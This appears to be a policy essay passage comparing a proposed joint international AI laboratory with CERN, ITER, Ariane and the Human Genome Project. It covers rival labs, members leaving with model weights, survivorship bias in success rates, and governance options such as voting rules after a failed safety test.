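CERN's largest accelerators had few direct competitors. A joint AI laboratory would have several from its first day, and they would compete with it for staff and processors as well as for discoveries. Some would be European. SPRIND, the German government's innovation agency, is running a competition meant to create three frontier AI laboratories in Europe, so Germany is funding possible rivals to the joint laboratory it is helping to found.

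Competition from Celera sped up the Human Genome Project, but the public scientists had an eight-year head start, and Celera could not spend a hundred times as much as they did. The public project also aimed to produce a complete genome that anyone could use for free, which a private company was unlikely to do. A public AI laboratory should probably also choose work that companies will not do or will not share. It will have trouble justifying its budget if it promises the same models as Google a year later.

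Losing a member hurts some kinds of project much more than others. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961 and Spain left in 1969 (rejoining in 1983), both mainly to save money, and the laboratory carried on. If a member had left ITER, the project would have had to replace unique components. An AI laboratory that collected cash and rented its computers would be closer to CERN in this respect, unless the departing country hosted the main data centre.

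A joint AI laboratory would also have a problem that CERN did not, since a departing member might take a copy of the weights, or at least staff who knew how to train a similar model. Countries usually leave scientific projects because they are tired of paying for them, so they are most likely to leave when the project is going badly. A strong member of an AI laboratory might instead be most tempted to leave just after a breakthrough, when it could exploit the result without the others.

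A notice period like CERN's would do little to stop a departing member from keeping the model weights. The founders could forbid this, but enforcing the rule would require access to the former member's computers. They could also divide the essential hardware among several countries, so that no member could run the largest models alone. That would make the laboratory slower and give every member a way to disrupt it. No big-science collaboration has tested either measure.

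### The proposals that nobody remembers

These comparisons all give a misleading idea of how often international laboratories succeed. People discuss CERN and ITER because they exist and are famous, while most proposals for such laboratories disappear without anyone studying them.

Suppose governments receive 40 proposals for joint laboratories over several decades. They establish 12, and eight eventually do what their founders wanted. Nine of the 12 become famous, the eight successes and one expensive failure.

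| What a historian counts | Projects | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous laboratories | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| All laboratories that governments founded | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| All proposals | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The laboratories are the same in every row, and which rate is relevant depends on the decision. The 67% is relevant to a government asked to join a laboratory whose agreement is ready to sign, and the 20% to someone deciding whether to spend years campaigning for a new one.

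The real numbers are unknown because nobody has a complete list of abandoned proposals. The International Linear Collider would be on it for now, because physicists published a full design in 2013 and no government has yet agreed to build it. An abandoned proposal is not always a failure, since governments sometimes reject a bad idea or find a cheaper way to do the same thing.

Looking only at famous collaborations can also leave out successful ones. Chatham House notes that CERN inspired organisations in molecular biology and astronomy. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory and the European Southern Observatory have both run for decades, but people arguing about AI seldom mention them. A fair sample would include more unremarkable successes as well as more forgotten failures. It would probably show that countries find it much harder to agree to found a laboratory than to run one, although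 that is a guess.

### Safety, a regional competitor or one global project

A safety-research body is the closest match to CERN. It could publish most of its work, start small, and run on a steady budget without matching the companies' spending. It would still struggle to get access to companies' models unless governments required companies to share safety information, as Chatham House notes they do in the aerospace industry. Without such a requirement, the body would learn about problems late, even if companies published their findings.

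Some safety research could avoid this difficulty. Chatham House suggests that research on how models work internally may not need the latest models. Researchers could also study models with published weights. The record therefore supports a joint body for basic safety research fairly well, but it offers little evidence about whether companies would let such a body test their unreleased models.

A regional competitor would resemble Ariane more than CERN. There is reasonably good evidence that one organisation should have clear authority, that payment should be mostly in cash, and that managers should choose suppliers on merit. The evidence that such a competitor could catch up is weak, because Ariane's competitors were not increasing their spending several-fold each year and rockets did not go out of date as fast as AI models do. A laboratory that looked for cheaper or more reliable methods,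 as EFAI may, would have a better chance than one that tried to match the largest companies' models.

A single global project has no real precedent. ITER brings together the United States, China and Russia, but its members never had to close competing programmes at home, and several are now building machines that may overtake it. A global AI project would have to persuade countries to give up their competing programmes.

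The case for attempting a joint laboratory depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare it with an American "AGI Manhattan Project", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme of that kind. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would risk defeat by a rival, war, and the loss of human control over AI. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which would leave more room for an agreement. These are reasons to cooperate on safety, but the United States and China could do that through inspections or joint research without building the most powerful models together.

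If they did build one laboratory, its voting rules would matter more than ITER's do. Suppose a new model fails a safety test and the members disagree about whether to continue. If stopping requires unanimity, one ambitious member can force the others to go on. Requiring unanimity to continue instead lets one cautious member halt the project, and the others may leave to finish the work themselves. ITER's members have had vetoes for nearly 20 years, but a deadlock there has usually only delayed the project and raised its cost.
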